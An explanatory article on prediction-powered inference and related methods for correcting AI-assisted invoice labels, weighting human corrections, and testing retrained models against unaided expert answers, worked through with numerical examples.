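Sometimes a firm needs an accurate total more than it needs each label to be right, such as when it wants to know what share of its invoices belong under "marketing". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that combines many cheap labels of uncertain quality with a small sample of trusted ones.

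Suppose 12% of 10,000 verified labels are "marketing". The firm draws another 500 invoices at random from the same period and has experts code them blind. Of these 500, 62 (12.4%) are "marketing" according to the clerks' verified labels, but only 42 (8.4%) are according to the experts. The verified labels overstate the share by 4 percentage points in the audit, so subtracting 4 points from 12% gives a corrected estimate of 8% for the large set.

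The 95% margin of error depends mostly on how often the two sets of labels differ:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / 500 + variance of the verified labels / 10,000).

If the clerks wrongly put 22 of the 500 invoices under "marketing" and missed 2 that belonged there, the margin is 2.0 points. The audit alone would give 8.4%, with a margin of 2.4 points. To reach 2.0 points with the audit alone, the firm would have to audit about 740 invoices. The verified labels alone would give a margin of only 0.6 points, but their estimate of 12% would be wrong.

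If the verified labels are poor enough, including them can make the estimate less precise than using the audit alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing how much weight, λ, to give them. In the example, the estimate becomes 12%λ + (8.4% − 12.4%λ). Setting λ to 0 ignores the verified labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even when the verified labels are biased. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many trusted labels to collect and warns that researchers who treat predictions as trusted labels will collect too few.

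This gives a better total but doesn't show which of the 10,000 labels are wrong. *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a related correction to training. One AI model labels every case, another estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, and people mostly review the suspicious ones. The researchers adjust the training penalty to make up for this uneven selection. On most of their datasets, the resulting models came within 2% of models trained entirely on human labels, with up to 90% less human work. But the method assumes the human answers are true, so it wouldn't correct for careless review.

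### Choosing what to train on

In the original example of 1,000 invoices, only 53% of the corrections were right, compared with 94.5% of the confirmations, even though a correction looks more trustworthy because the clerk must at least have disagreed with the model.

Corrections are valuable because they are concentrated where the model is wrong, but giving them more weight can introduce new errors. The 2 corrections would outweigh the 38 wrong approvals of design tools only if each counted more than 19 times as much as an approval. But the clerk also rejects 5% of correct codes. If she tends to replace a particular correct code with the same wrong one, any weight above 19 would also make those mistakes outweigh her correct approvals of that code.

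It would be safer for a second expert to settle the 95 rejected suggestions without seeing either code, and for the firm to use the results to decide what else to check. If the expert agrees that two design tools belong under "software", the firm can look up the other 38.

Waiting before training on an approval also removes some errors. The firm could hold back new labels until its accountants close the month, and update the label whenever somebody recodes an invoice. This helps only if somebody looks at the invoice again. In the earlier audit example, waiting until the end of the year would have reduced the share of wrong labels only from 5.5% to 5.0%.

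Delay is harder to combine with the reinforcement learning that Cursor uses for its coding agent, because that training needs fresh data. Jackson and colleagues say that data from older versions of the model would make training harder and raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

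Having experts regularly label some cases without AI can supply much of the missing information: the model's accuracy, the matrix and the audit sample. Simply adding those cases to the training data may not be enough. If experts correctly code 50 of 1,000 design-tool invoices unaided, and clerks still approve "marketing" for 60% of the other 950, the database has 430 labels for "software" and 570 for "marketing". Counting each unaided label four times would give "software" a narrow majority, 580 to 570. Hendrycks and colleagues instead train on trusted labels as they are and apply the matrix only to the rest. Both approaches require experts who know the firm's rules.

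### Testing before release

Cursor runs each retrained version of its agent through a set of tests and releases it only if it shows no significant decline. An accounting firm can do the same, but its test answers have to come from people who worked without the AI's suggestions.

Suppose a 1,000-invoice test includes 40 invoices for design tools. The old model wrongly labels all 40 "marketing", a retrained model labels them all correctly, and the two do equally well on the rest. If the test answers come from the clerk's ordinary reviews, 38 of the 40 are marked "marketing". The old model matches 38 of those answers and the new one matches 2, so the new model appears to be 3.6 percentage points worse and the firm rejects it. If the test instead uses correct, unaided answers, the new model scores 4 points higher.

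The firm should also set a minimum score for each important kind of invoice, because a model can improve overall while getting worse on invoices for design tools. The test invoices must stay out of the training data, and experts need to add new ones regularly. If the firm retrains every day and keeps using the same test, a version that is no better will eventually pass by luck.
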